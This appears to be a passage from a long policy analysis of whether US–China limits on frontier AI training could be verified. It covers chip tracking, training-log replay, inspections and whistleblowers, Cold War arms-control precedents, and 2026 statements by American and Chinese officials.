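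Scher and Thiergart suggest making such a run physically difficult. A data centre that serves the public could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. At the speeds assumed above, a single group would need about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 62 years to reach 10²⁶. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not the code.

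Checks on public-facing chips would work only in data centres that do no large training of their own. They would also need to resist tricks such as compressing the training updates or disguising them as text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* identified no prototype accurate enough to show that such checks would work.

### Checking the log by repeating the work

A false log can look consistent, so inspectors would want to repeat some of the training. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model during a training run. Inspectors could resume training from one of these copies, using the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the next copy.

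Inspectors could check a small part of a training run and still be fairly confident about the rest. Suppose a log covers 1,000 segments of training and the company has faked 100 of them. If each check reliably recognises a fake, 44 checks chosen at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, those checks would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,300 chips could do in 100 days.

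That assumption is doubtful. Repeating a training run often gives slightly different results, so inspectors must tolerate small differences, and a skilled cheat could construct a fake that stays within that tolerance. The method also does not cover work that the company left out of the log. Inspectors would still need taps, meters or some other way to account for the remaining chip time.

Repeating the work requires the model, the code and the training data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose that the two countries build and guard a neutral data centre where neither could see the other's files. During a run, the company would hand over cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from the data. They reveal nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it. Later, the company would bring the full data to the neutral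 centre, where software would check it against the commitments, repeat parts of the run, and report only whether the company had complied.

Lawfare describes a cryptographic principle that lets one party run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, while the other party sees only the result. Dong makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, so the idea also has some support among Chinese experts.

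Some current AI chips can already do this on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. Doing it between rival governments is much harder, because the neutral centre would hold material that both countries' intelligence services would want to steal. A security flaw there could do more harm than any ordinary inspection. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Still, this approach is the most direct answer to the fear that inspectors will learn more than whether a country is complying.

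### Inspectors, insiders and spies

Visits can make up for some of the missing technology. Inspectors with cameras can keep track of chips that cannot report their own location. If inspectors can see a data centre's code for a time, they can learn to recognise each kind of job from its power use. Scher and Thiergart emphasise this substitution, which is why they think many agreements could be verified even if governments wanted them very soon. However, visits expose more information, including the building's layout and its other customers. A violator might also remove evidence before a visit or keep the prohibited work at a site the inspectors have no right to enter.

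Short-notice visits reduce that risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory. The other country has no right to refuse, although no member has ever demanded such an inspection. The paper also mentions the government inspectors who have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

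Employees may know about violations that no device detects. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting an illegal run, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. For a team of 20, it would be 18%. Assuming independence overstates these chances if a government chooses loyal staff, watches them closely and threatens their families. To encourage reporting, Scher suggests rewards, anonymous channels, and asylum for whistleblowers and their relatives.

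Interviews may also catch people who did not intend to confess, because a group that has agreed to lie must keep its story consistent. The main risk to the inspected country is that its staff reveal information unrelated to the inspection. To limit this, the two governments could agree on a narrow list of questions, and the inspected country could have one of its own officials attend. Baker and colleagues say that interviews and whistleblower programmes could both start with little preparation, but that it is unclear how effective they would be. Their effectiveness will probably decline as AI does more of the work and companies need fewer people.

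Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages without the other government's permission. But a state may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its sources and methods, and other countries may not believe an accusation they cannot check. Scher also expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

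### Why a fixed threshold weakens

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, a system that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ four years later. Developers could then train it in 100 days on about 360 chips, using half a megawatt. A rule that covered only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer apply to it. A lower threshold could still cover it, but inspectors would then have to monitor far smaller computers.

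Secret advances in training efficiency cause a different problem. If one country discovers a way to train the same system with a third of the compute, it can stay below the threshold and still build what the rule was meant to cover. Inspectors would find no violation because the country would be complying with the limit, and the other country would not know that the threshold needed lowering.

Developers may also learn to spread a run over many sites. If the 29,000 chips were divided among 100 sites, each site would have 290 chips and draw 0.4 MW, making it as inconspicuous as the entire 10²⁴ run. Satellites would then be of little use. A chip register would work as well as before, because the same number of chips would be missing from it, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will lose almost no efficiency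 by spreading a run out, and still think that states could verify rules on data centres after a few years of work.

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the ban would cover runs of the size already used to train existing models.

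Under MIRI's draft proposal, three chips could reach the lower training threshold in 100 days. Satellites cannot detect so few chips, so the proposal relies on company reports, intelligence work and inspections to locate existing chips, and on tracking new ones from the factory. It also restricts research on algorithms, because more efficient training would otherwise make the thresholds too high. MIRI's team believes the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warns that further progress could undermine it and that the political will does not yet exist.

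That confidence seems too high for the lower threshold. Someone could do a great deal of prohibited training with a few hundred unregistered chips, and the draft relies on intelligence agencies and police forces to find them. Baker and colleagues make more modest claims. They consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they doubt that anyone could indefinitely prevent a fixed level of capability from spreading. They think verification could give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build similar systems.

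### How close the methods are to use

In August 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* listed building tamper-proof hardware that protects secrets as a task for future research. Later studies have described such hardware in much more detail and estimated how long it might take to develop.

| Method | Estimated time or preparation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
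| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Checks on exported chips | About one year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
| New security features inside the chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
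| Verification of rules on data-centre computing | Feasible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

These estimates differ because they cover different work. Engineers might build a monitoring device in months, but they would then have to show that a hostile government could not defeat it. Baker and colleagues expect that a state will be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend running pilot projects, then having some of the world's best security experts attack the equipment before it is mass-produced.

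All of this is expert judgement about systems that mostly do not exist. The studies also share contributors. Miles Brundage helped write both the RAND paper and the Oxford report, and Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford report, MIRI's draft and his paper with Thiergart. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

Slow progress does not prove that the engineering is impossible, because Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems they identified had received little or no work by early 2025. Computer security usually relies on trusting someone, such as the chip designer or the owner of the data centre. In an agreement between rival governments, all of these parties might conspire against the inspector, and few engineers had tried to solve that problem.

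The most recent assessment is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. It discusses oversight-based verification (such as inspectors), proof-based verification (such as cryptographic commitments) and infrastructure-based verification (such as monitoring equipment in data centres) as complementary approaches. The researchers describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity and call for more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. At the end of 2026, experts from both sides therefore regarded verification as a practical research problem but did not claim to have a finished system.

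### Easier and harder rules

Inspectors could verify some agreements without finding every chip in a rival country. For example, a country could show that it had given a particular model a particular safety test without proving that it had no other models. Inspectors would need to know that they had the right model and that nobody had tampered with the result. Harack and colleagues also think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, since its members would run the project together.

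A promise that a model is safe is harder to check. Baker and colleagues distinguish between following a rule and being safe. Inspectors may be able to establish that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of compute, or that the model scored below a certain level on a test, but whether that makes the model safe depends on how good the rule is. The tests are also imprecise, and Scher and Thiergart say the science behind them is still at an early stage.

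Limits on military uses of AI are even harder to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Weapons move around, armed forces have strong reasons to hide how they work, and a drone that runs its own software can't be monitored through a data centre's power meter.

Limits on algorithm research may be the hardest to check. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. Some important ideas show their value only in larger experiments, which would be easier to notice. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, and his 28 proposed measures include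 code reviews, interviews and sting operations. He guesses informally that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors would obey the law. That would slow progress greatly, but it would not reassure a government that feared a small secret team in its rival's intelligence services.

AI systems may soon do much of this research. Copies of an AI system are easier to hide than a team of scientists, but governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than they could monitor people without raising the same legal objections.

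### Which claim of infeasibility survives

David Sacks's statement that the United States cannot verify Chinese compliance at all is too broad, because a secret data centre with 29,000 chips would leave traces. It is close to the truth for a few hundred unregistered chips, small-scale research and software inside weapons. The difficulty of verification therefore better explains the lack of an agreement to halt all progress towards superintelligence than the lack of one limiting only the very largest training runs.

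Scher and Thiergart say that many agreements could be verified soon, while Harack and colleagues answer "No" when asked whether rules on data-centre computing can be verified today. Much of the disagreement comes from what they expect governments to accept. Scher and Thiergart allow physical access to make up for missing technology, whereas Harack and colleagues want a system that would protect even the secrets of armies and intelligence agencies. Between 2023 and 2026, the only methods that were ready were intrusive ones that did not protect secrets. A government could therefore honestly have said that it knew of no acceptable way to verify a cap.

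*How to Catch a GPU* treats verification as a technical question but warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop an agreement before technical limits do. It also does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

No one yet knows how likely a complete verification system would be to catch cheating. The odds can be calculated for chip inspections, where checking 157 registered chips instead of 100 would raise the chance of noticing 29,000 missing ones from 95% to 99%. There is no comparable figure for taps that nobody has built or for whistleblowers in a secret state project, and a country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check. Someone who believes the AI race is winner-take-all will not accept that uncertainty. It matters much less for a promise to declare large training runs, because a country that is allowed to train the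 same system openly gains less from hiding it.

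## Earlier agreements between rivals that could not be verified

Rival governments have often signed agreements with weak verification or none. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The scores were based on, among other things, how many verification methods an agreement set up, how much access inspectors had, and whether inspections were automatic or could be refused. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at about 59. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, and a treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed scored 14.

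More dangerous weapons tended to have stronger verification, but the average difference was only 14 points. Wan and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation explains the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Verification was strongest in agreements between two countries that had equal reason and ability to demand it.

These scores come from a two-day research event and do not show how often rivals have made agreements they could not verify. They measure the verification that an agreement provides for, but each side may also be able to observe much of the other's compliance from outside. The individual cases are more informative, especially if limits on what a country may build or test are considered separately from rules about how it behaves.

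### Nuclear tests

The first limit on nuclear testing had no inspections. In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), all three countries carried out last-minute tests that autumn and then stopped. The halt lasted almost three years.

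The Soviet Union ended the halt in testing openly, with a broadcast announcement in August 1961, although American officials had worried that it was testing in secret. A Soviet negotiator later explained that the United States had been ahead in weapons development and that his country could not let it keep that advantage. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had done so.

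Negotiators had meanwhile been trying to make the halt permanent. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from the radioactive debris, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked for 20 visits a year, about a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, and later for eight to ten. By March 1963, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported, the United States was asking for seven, and the Soviet Union refused to allow more than three.

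A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed the number of visits with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, and the Soviet side believed that the United States would accept two to four. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy to accept this "offer". Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an account of the talks by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

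Neither number would have given much certainty. If there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits would have had a 53% chance of including at least one test, and three visits a 27% chance. If only one tremor were a secret test, the chances would have been 7% and 3%. Inspectors could have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Both numbers were political judgements, as Daley argues. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six visits or even five. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from April 1963, describes a Western compromise believed to be 30 visits over seven years, or just over four a year.

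Khrushchev also refused because, as he wrote in his memoirs, inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the American ambassador's talks with Khrushchev shows that the ambassador had guessed this in July 1962. The suspicion of spying also had some basis, because Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. Coe and Vaynman later described this problem as the transparency–security trade-off.

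On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three visits. He told Kennedy's envoy, W. Averell Harriman, that American promises not to spy reminded him of a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch, Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as that person looked away (Harriman, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*). Khrushchev still wanted to ban all tests, but without inspections, and Harriman refused.

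Both men were willing to ban tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, where neither side needed inspectors. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty three weeks later, leaving underground tests legal. The treaty has no international verification, as Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* explains, and each country relies on its national technical means.

The governments had several reasons to sign. The public feared radioactive fallout, and Kennedy hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly to China. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, the Soviet Union's rival for leadership of the communist world, by leaving it one of the few countries outside a popular treaty.

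The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 550 atmospheric tests before the treaty and then stopped. However, their underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty also prohibited. In January 1965 American monitors in the Far East collected debris from a Soviet test, and the Soviet ambassador denied that any had left his country. An American test in December 1970 sent radioactive particles into Canada. Both governments could detect these violations without inspectors but chose to tolerate them. According to the National Security Archive (2013), they came to keep such incidents quiet because publicity would have increased opposition to all nuclear testing.

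The test ban is good evidence for the verification explanation, because the two sides banned the tests they could detect from outside and left out those that seemed to require on-site inspections. But verification was not the only obstacle to a complete ban. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff told the administration in April 1963 that America needed to keep testing in all environments to achieve or maintain superiority. Their opposition in the Senate could have defeated any treaty, so a complete ban might have failed even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections.

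The two governments also reached some agreement on testing despite their dispute over underground tests. The United States and China could have followed this example with AI by limiting only the largest training runs, which are the hardest to hide.

### Weapons that nobody could count

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons with almost no means of checking compliance. It has no inspectors, and a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellites were little help because a biological weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory.

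The United States gave up little by signing the convention. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and his government saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union treated the convention as an opportunity. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports that the Soviets began building a vast secret programme immediately after signing, and that South Africa and Iraq also cheated.

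In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

This is the clearest case of an unverified limit failing. It also weakens the simplest form of the verification explanation, since the two rivals agreed without inspections. However, governments may have become less willing to sign such agreements after learning what the Soviet Union had done.

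The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 were even less formal and involved no treaty. In September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and land-based short-range nuclear missiles, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, extended them in January 1992. Neither country let the other inspect its stores, and the warheads were small enough to keep almost anywhere, so neither could count what the other had left.

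Bush was in a hurry because the Soviet Union was breaking apart, with nuclear weapons spread across several of its republics. A treaty might have taken years. He could also go first at little risk, because the end of the Cold War had left many of the American weapons with little purpose. Both countries withdrew thousands of warheads. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises, and without inspections the two countries had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

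The initiatives are a more encouraging precedent than the Biological Weapons Convention, but they depended on both leaders wanting to get rid of the weapons, and AI companies do not usually want to give up their best models.

### Ships at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft followed each other closely, made threatening manoeuvres and sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The talks led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two countries signed in May 1972.

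The agreement regulated how ships behaved near each other but did not limit the size of either navy. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, ships had to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvres in areas of heavy traffic. Ships watching the other navy had to keep a safe distance. Each navy could see whether the other was obeying, because any violation would happen in front of its own crews.

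The U.S. and Soviet navies both wanted to avoid losing ships or starting a war by accident. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiations took only two sessions of nine days each. He attributes this to the naval staffs' practical approach and their success in avoiding political attention.

The number of incidents fell substantially over the first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). The Soviet Navy seriously breached the agreement in September 1983, when it harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage of a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter had shot down. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and Admiral Sylvester Foley, the American commander in the Pacific, recalled that the harassment stopped. This was one of the worst periods of the Cold War, so the agreement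 did not need friendly relations to be useful.

### Where the missiles point

In June 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that the United States and China would no longer aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Neither country could confirm what was in the other's missile computers. The United States and Russia had made the same promise in 1994, also without letting outsiders check, as The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* reported.

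At the news conference, Clinton justified the agreement by saying it would completely eliminate the risk of an accidental launch, show mutual trust, and send a helpful signal after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons (*The President's News Conference With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998). The first claim was too strong. An accidental launch could still happen, although it would be less dangerous if the missile had no target in the other country, and crews could retarget a missile within minutes.

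*U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998) reported that an earlier attempt at a targeting pact had failed because China wanted both countries to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States had always rejected such promises as "essentially meaningless and unverifiable", although the targeting promise it wanted from China was equally meaningless and unverifiable.

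The difference was that the United States had more to lose by promising not to use nuclear weapons first. An official told Erlanger that alliances in Asia were a reason to keep the existing policy, since Japan and other countries relied on American nuclear protection. China eventually dropped its condition, and *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* quotes Clinton's assurance that American policy had not changed.

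The US government may have sincerely doubted that it could verify a no-first-use promise, but it set such doubts aside when it wanted an agreement that required little of it. If an official complains that an AI agreement would be unverifiable, that complaint should likewise be compared with what the official's government has signed elsewhere.

Nobody outside the two governments knows whether they complied. The promise was also so easy to reverse that compliance made little military difference.

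### Hacking for commercial gain

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. They did not promise to stop spying for national security. Obama wanted to protect American companies, and Xi had reason to avoid the economic sanctions that the United States was reportedly preparing.

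Compliance was partly visible because security firms investigate intrusions and can sometimes trace them to particular groups. They have more trouble establishing who ordered an intrusion and why. Stolen plans for a navigation system, for example, might be used to help an army, which would not violate the agreement, or a company, which would.

The main public evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security firm FireEye. FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or supporting Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into the networks of American organisations.

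| Period | Published figure |
|---|---|
| 2013 | About 60 to 70 Chinese groups under observation |
| April 2014 | More than 70 active intrusions |
| 2014 | About 60 to 70 active intrusions in a month |
| From autumn 2015 | Fewer than 10 active intrusions in a month |
| September 2015 to June 2016 | 13 groups active against companies in the United States, Europe and Japan |

The numbers of groups and the April 2014 count come from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), and the two monthly ranges come from Lawfare's reading of FireEye's chart. The monthly numbers add up to far more than 262, presumably because they count an intrusion in every month it lasted. FireEye could also observe only some networks, mainly its customers', and a group that became better at hiding would have looked like one that had stopped.

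Security executives and government advisers told Reuters in June 2016 that China appeared to be keeping its promise (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016). FireEye was more cautious, because intrusions had started to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. They fell further just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this second drop to avoid bad publicity.

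FireEye offered three other explanations for the decline. Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for themselves. Security firms and newspapers had exposed several Chinese operations in 2013. The US government had also begun to punish hacking, starting with criminal charges against five Chinese military officers in May 2014. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's efforts against economic espionage, emphasised those charges.

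The timing makes it unlikely that the agreement caused most of the fall, although it may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards. The threat of sanctions might also have led to both the agreement and some of the restraint.

Intrusions did not stop entirely. In Fortune's *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016), an interviewee discussing FireEye's findings said groups were still breaking in and packaging data, but the company had not seen them steal it in 2015 or 2016. But FireEye's own report mentions data stolen from a semiconductor firm as late as July 2015, two months before the agreement. By the end of 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

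The agreement may have brought a year or two of partial restraint, less than its supporters hoped for. The United States lost little by trying, since it said it did not steal secrets for its companies anyway and it could still impose sanctions.

### Who pays when the other side cheats

In May 2026, shortly before President Trump was due to meet Xi, R Street advised the United States to talk to China about AI but not to sign anything. It argued that a limit that is hard to verify penalises the country that complies, because its rival gains an advantage by cheating.

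R Street uses the Biological Weapons Convention to show how a country can cheat in secret. Its other example is the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other countries had spent years planning their navies around the limits. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be harder to verify, because AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage to measure and permitted research looks the same as prohibited research.

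The naval example does not support the point about verification. Japan announced that it was leaving the treaty, and the other countries could count tonnage, as R Street assumes in its comparison with AI. Better inspections would not have kept Japan in. Its withdrawal is an example of Fearon's commitment problem, which verification does not solve.

The biological example is much stronger, though R Street overstates what the United States lost under the convention, because the country had given up biological weapons three years earlier. A country would lose far more if it abandoned a valuable AI programme because of a treaty while its rival continued in secret.

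In these cases, the harm to a country that complied while its rival cheated depended on how much the country had given up and how soon it would notice the cheating.

| Agreement | What a complying country gave up | When it would notice a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing halt, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | Soon, except for some underground tests |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests above ground, underwater and in space | Soon |
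| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | Possibly never |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres near the other navy | Immediately |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Many short-range nuclear weapons | Possibly never |
| Targeting pledge, 1998 | A few minutes of readiness at most | Probably never |
| Cyber theft pledge, 2015 | Hacking to help its own companies | Sometimes, after an investigation |

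R Street's warning applies to limits on valuable weapons that a rival can keep in secret. It is much less relevant to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, because a captain could see a violation and respond at once. It also hardly applies to the targeting pledge. Violations of that pledge were invisible, but a country that discovered one could retarget its own missiles within minutes.

The same test gives different results for different AI agreements. A country that paused its largest training runs would fall behind a cheating rival, but it could resume quickly if it still had its chips and staff. If it had also stopped building data centres, it might need years to catch up, like the navies in R Street's example.

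R Street accepts much of this. It calls the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow valuable, and it supports dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels for AI because none of them would hold back American developers. Its argument against limits on AI development therefore gives neither government a reason to refuse a hotline.

### What a few famous cases cannot show

Governments signed or announced all of these agreements. Estimating how often poor verification prevents an agreement also requires studying proposals that failed, such as the Soviet offer to ban all nuclear tests without inspections. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, compiled a dataset of all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with the dates of any signatures. A researcher could use it to compare proposals that were easy to verify with those that were not. This comparison would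 still miss ideas that officials dropped before proposing them, perhaps because they expected verification to be impossible.

A good record of compliance may also mean only that an agreement required little of its parties, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued about treaties in general. The targeting pledge and the Incidents at Sea Agreement required much smaller sacrifices than a strict limit on AI would.

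Records of compliance are least reliable where verification was weakest. In 1975 an observer could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the Soviet programme was still secret. Some promises that now appear to have been kept may also have been broken in secret.

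## What the two governments said and did about verification

In a Fox News interview on 16 September 2026, David Sacks gave the bluntest official account of verification as the obstacle. He said that, unlike in the Cold War, it would be impossible to tell whether the other side was honouring its commitments. Associated Press quoted him as saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." He also said that China had "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI. If so, verification was not the immediate obstacle, because China had made no commitment that could be checked.

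Sacks was an influential adviser but not a negotiator. He had stepped down as the president's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency in May, though he still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China.

### What American officials said

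The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress, had made the same complaint before Sacks's interview. In March 2021 it reported that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was not yet technically verifiable. It opposed a global ban on such weapons but urged the Defense and Energy departments to work on ways of verifying future agreements.

Accounts from the next few years gave other reasons for the lack of progress. Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) reported analysts' view that the two countries could not agree on which problems they were trying to solve. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) pointed to growing commercial competition and different priorities for governing AI. Jake Sullivan made his remarks about verification after he left office, so they are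 weaker evidence of what held the Biden administration back.

Sacks had once been optimistic about a different kind of verification, checking the location of AI chips. In a speech on 10 June 2025, he dismissed fears that smugglers could carry off advanced chips, which sit in two-ton server racks eight feet tall. "It's very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be," he said, according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*.

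Sacks was talking about where exported chips are, not what they are computing, but the same point applies to a limit on large training runs. At 72 chips to a rack, as in some recent Nvidia systems, the 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fill about 400 racks. At Sacks's figure of two tons a rack, they would weigh 800 tons. American inspectors would still need access to a Chinese data centre to count them.

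Sacks also had reasons unrelated to verification for opposing a limit. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in June 2026, in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

Sacks was more relaxed about agreements that required little of the United States. In May 2026 he supported exploratory talks and cited the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons as an earlier success, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Neither government can verify the other's compliance with that statement. Sacks accepted an unverifiable promise when it placed no limit on American development, as the Clinton administration had with its targeting pledge.

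Bessent instead expected China to refuse. On 8 September he said: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Trump and his advisers also argued that China might make a promise and then "flake out" while the United States held back, according to the correspondent Emily Feng in NPR's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026). But inspections would not prevent a country from backing out openly, as the Soviet Union did when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

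Trump rejected the need for a limit altogether, so easier verification would not have given him a reason to accept one. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026), he called concern about the technology an "AI Hoax", and Vice President JD Vance described AI executives' requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse".

### What Chinese officials and state media said

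Chinese objections were mostly about American motives. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to the Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* reported that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize computing power.

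In a post that many observers took as a signal of Beijing's terms for the September talks, CCTV set two conditions: Washington should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and it should first prove that any rules were equally effective against American companies. In the translation used by the Center for American Progress, CCTV asked whether the United States should investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict its models.

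The second condition is partly a demand for verification, because an audit would let outsiders see whether American companies were obeying their own government's rules. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States had already met most of it. The Trump administration had restricted the release of some Anthropic and OpenAI models, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and Illinois had passed a law requiring independent audits. But the federal rules were secret and the Illinois audits would not begin until January 2028, so Beijing could check little. The post may also have been meant more to embarrass Washington than to open a negotiation.

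Beijing may not have wanted a slowdown in any case. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers and companies think AI that could rapidly improve itself is still far off. They worry more about political and social risks, and the companies want to catch up with their American rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that Beijing would see any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it distrusts.

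Governments have decades of experience in counting nuclear missiles and launchers, but China still refuses to join a nuclear arms control agreement with the United States and Russia. It argues that its arsenal is not on the same level as theirs, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026). China might also reject verifiable limits on AI if it is behind in that field.

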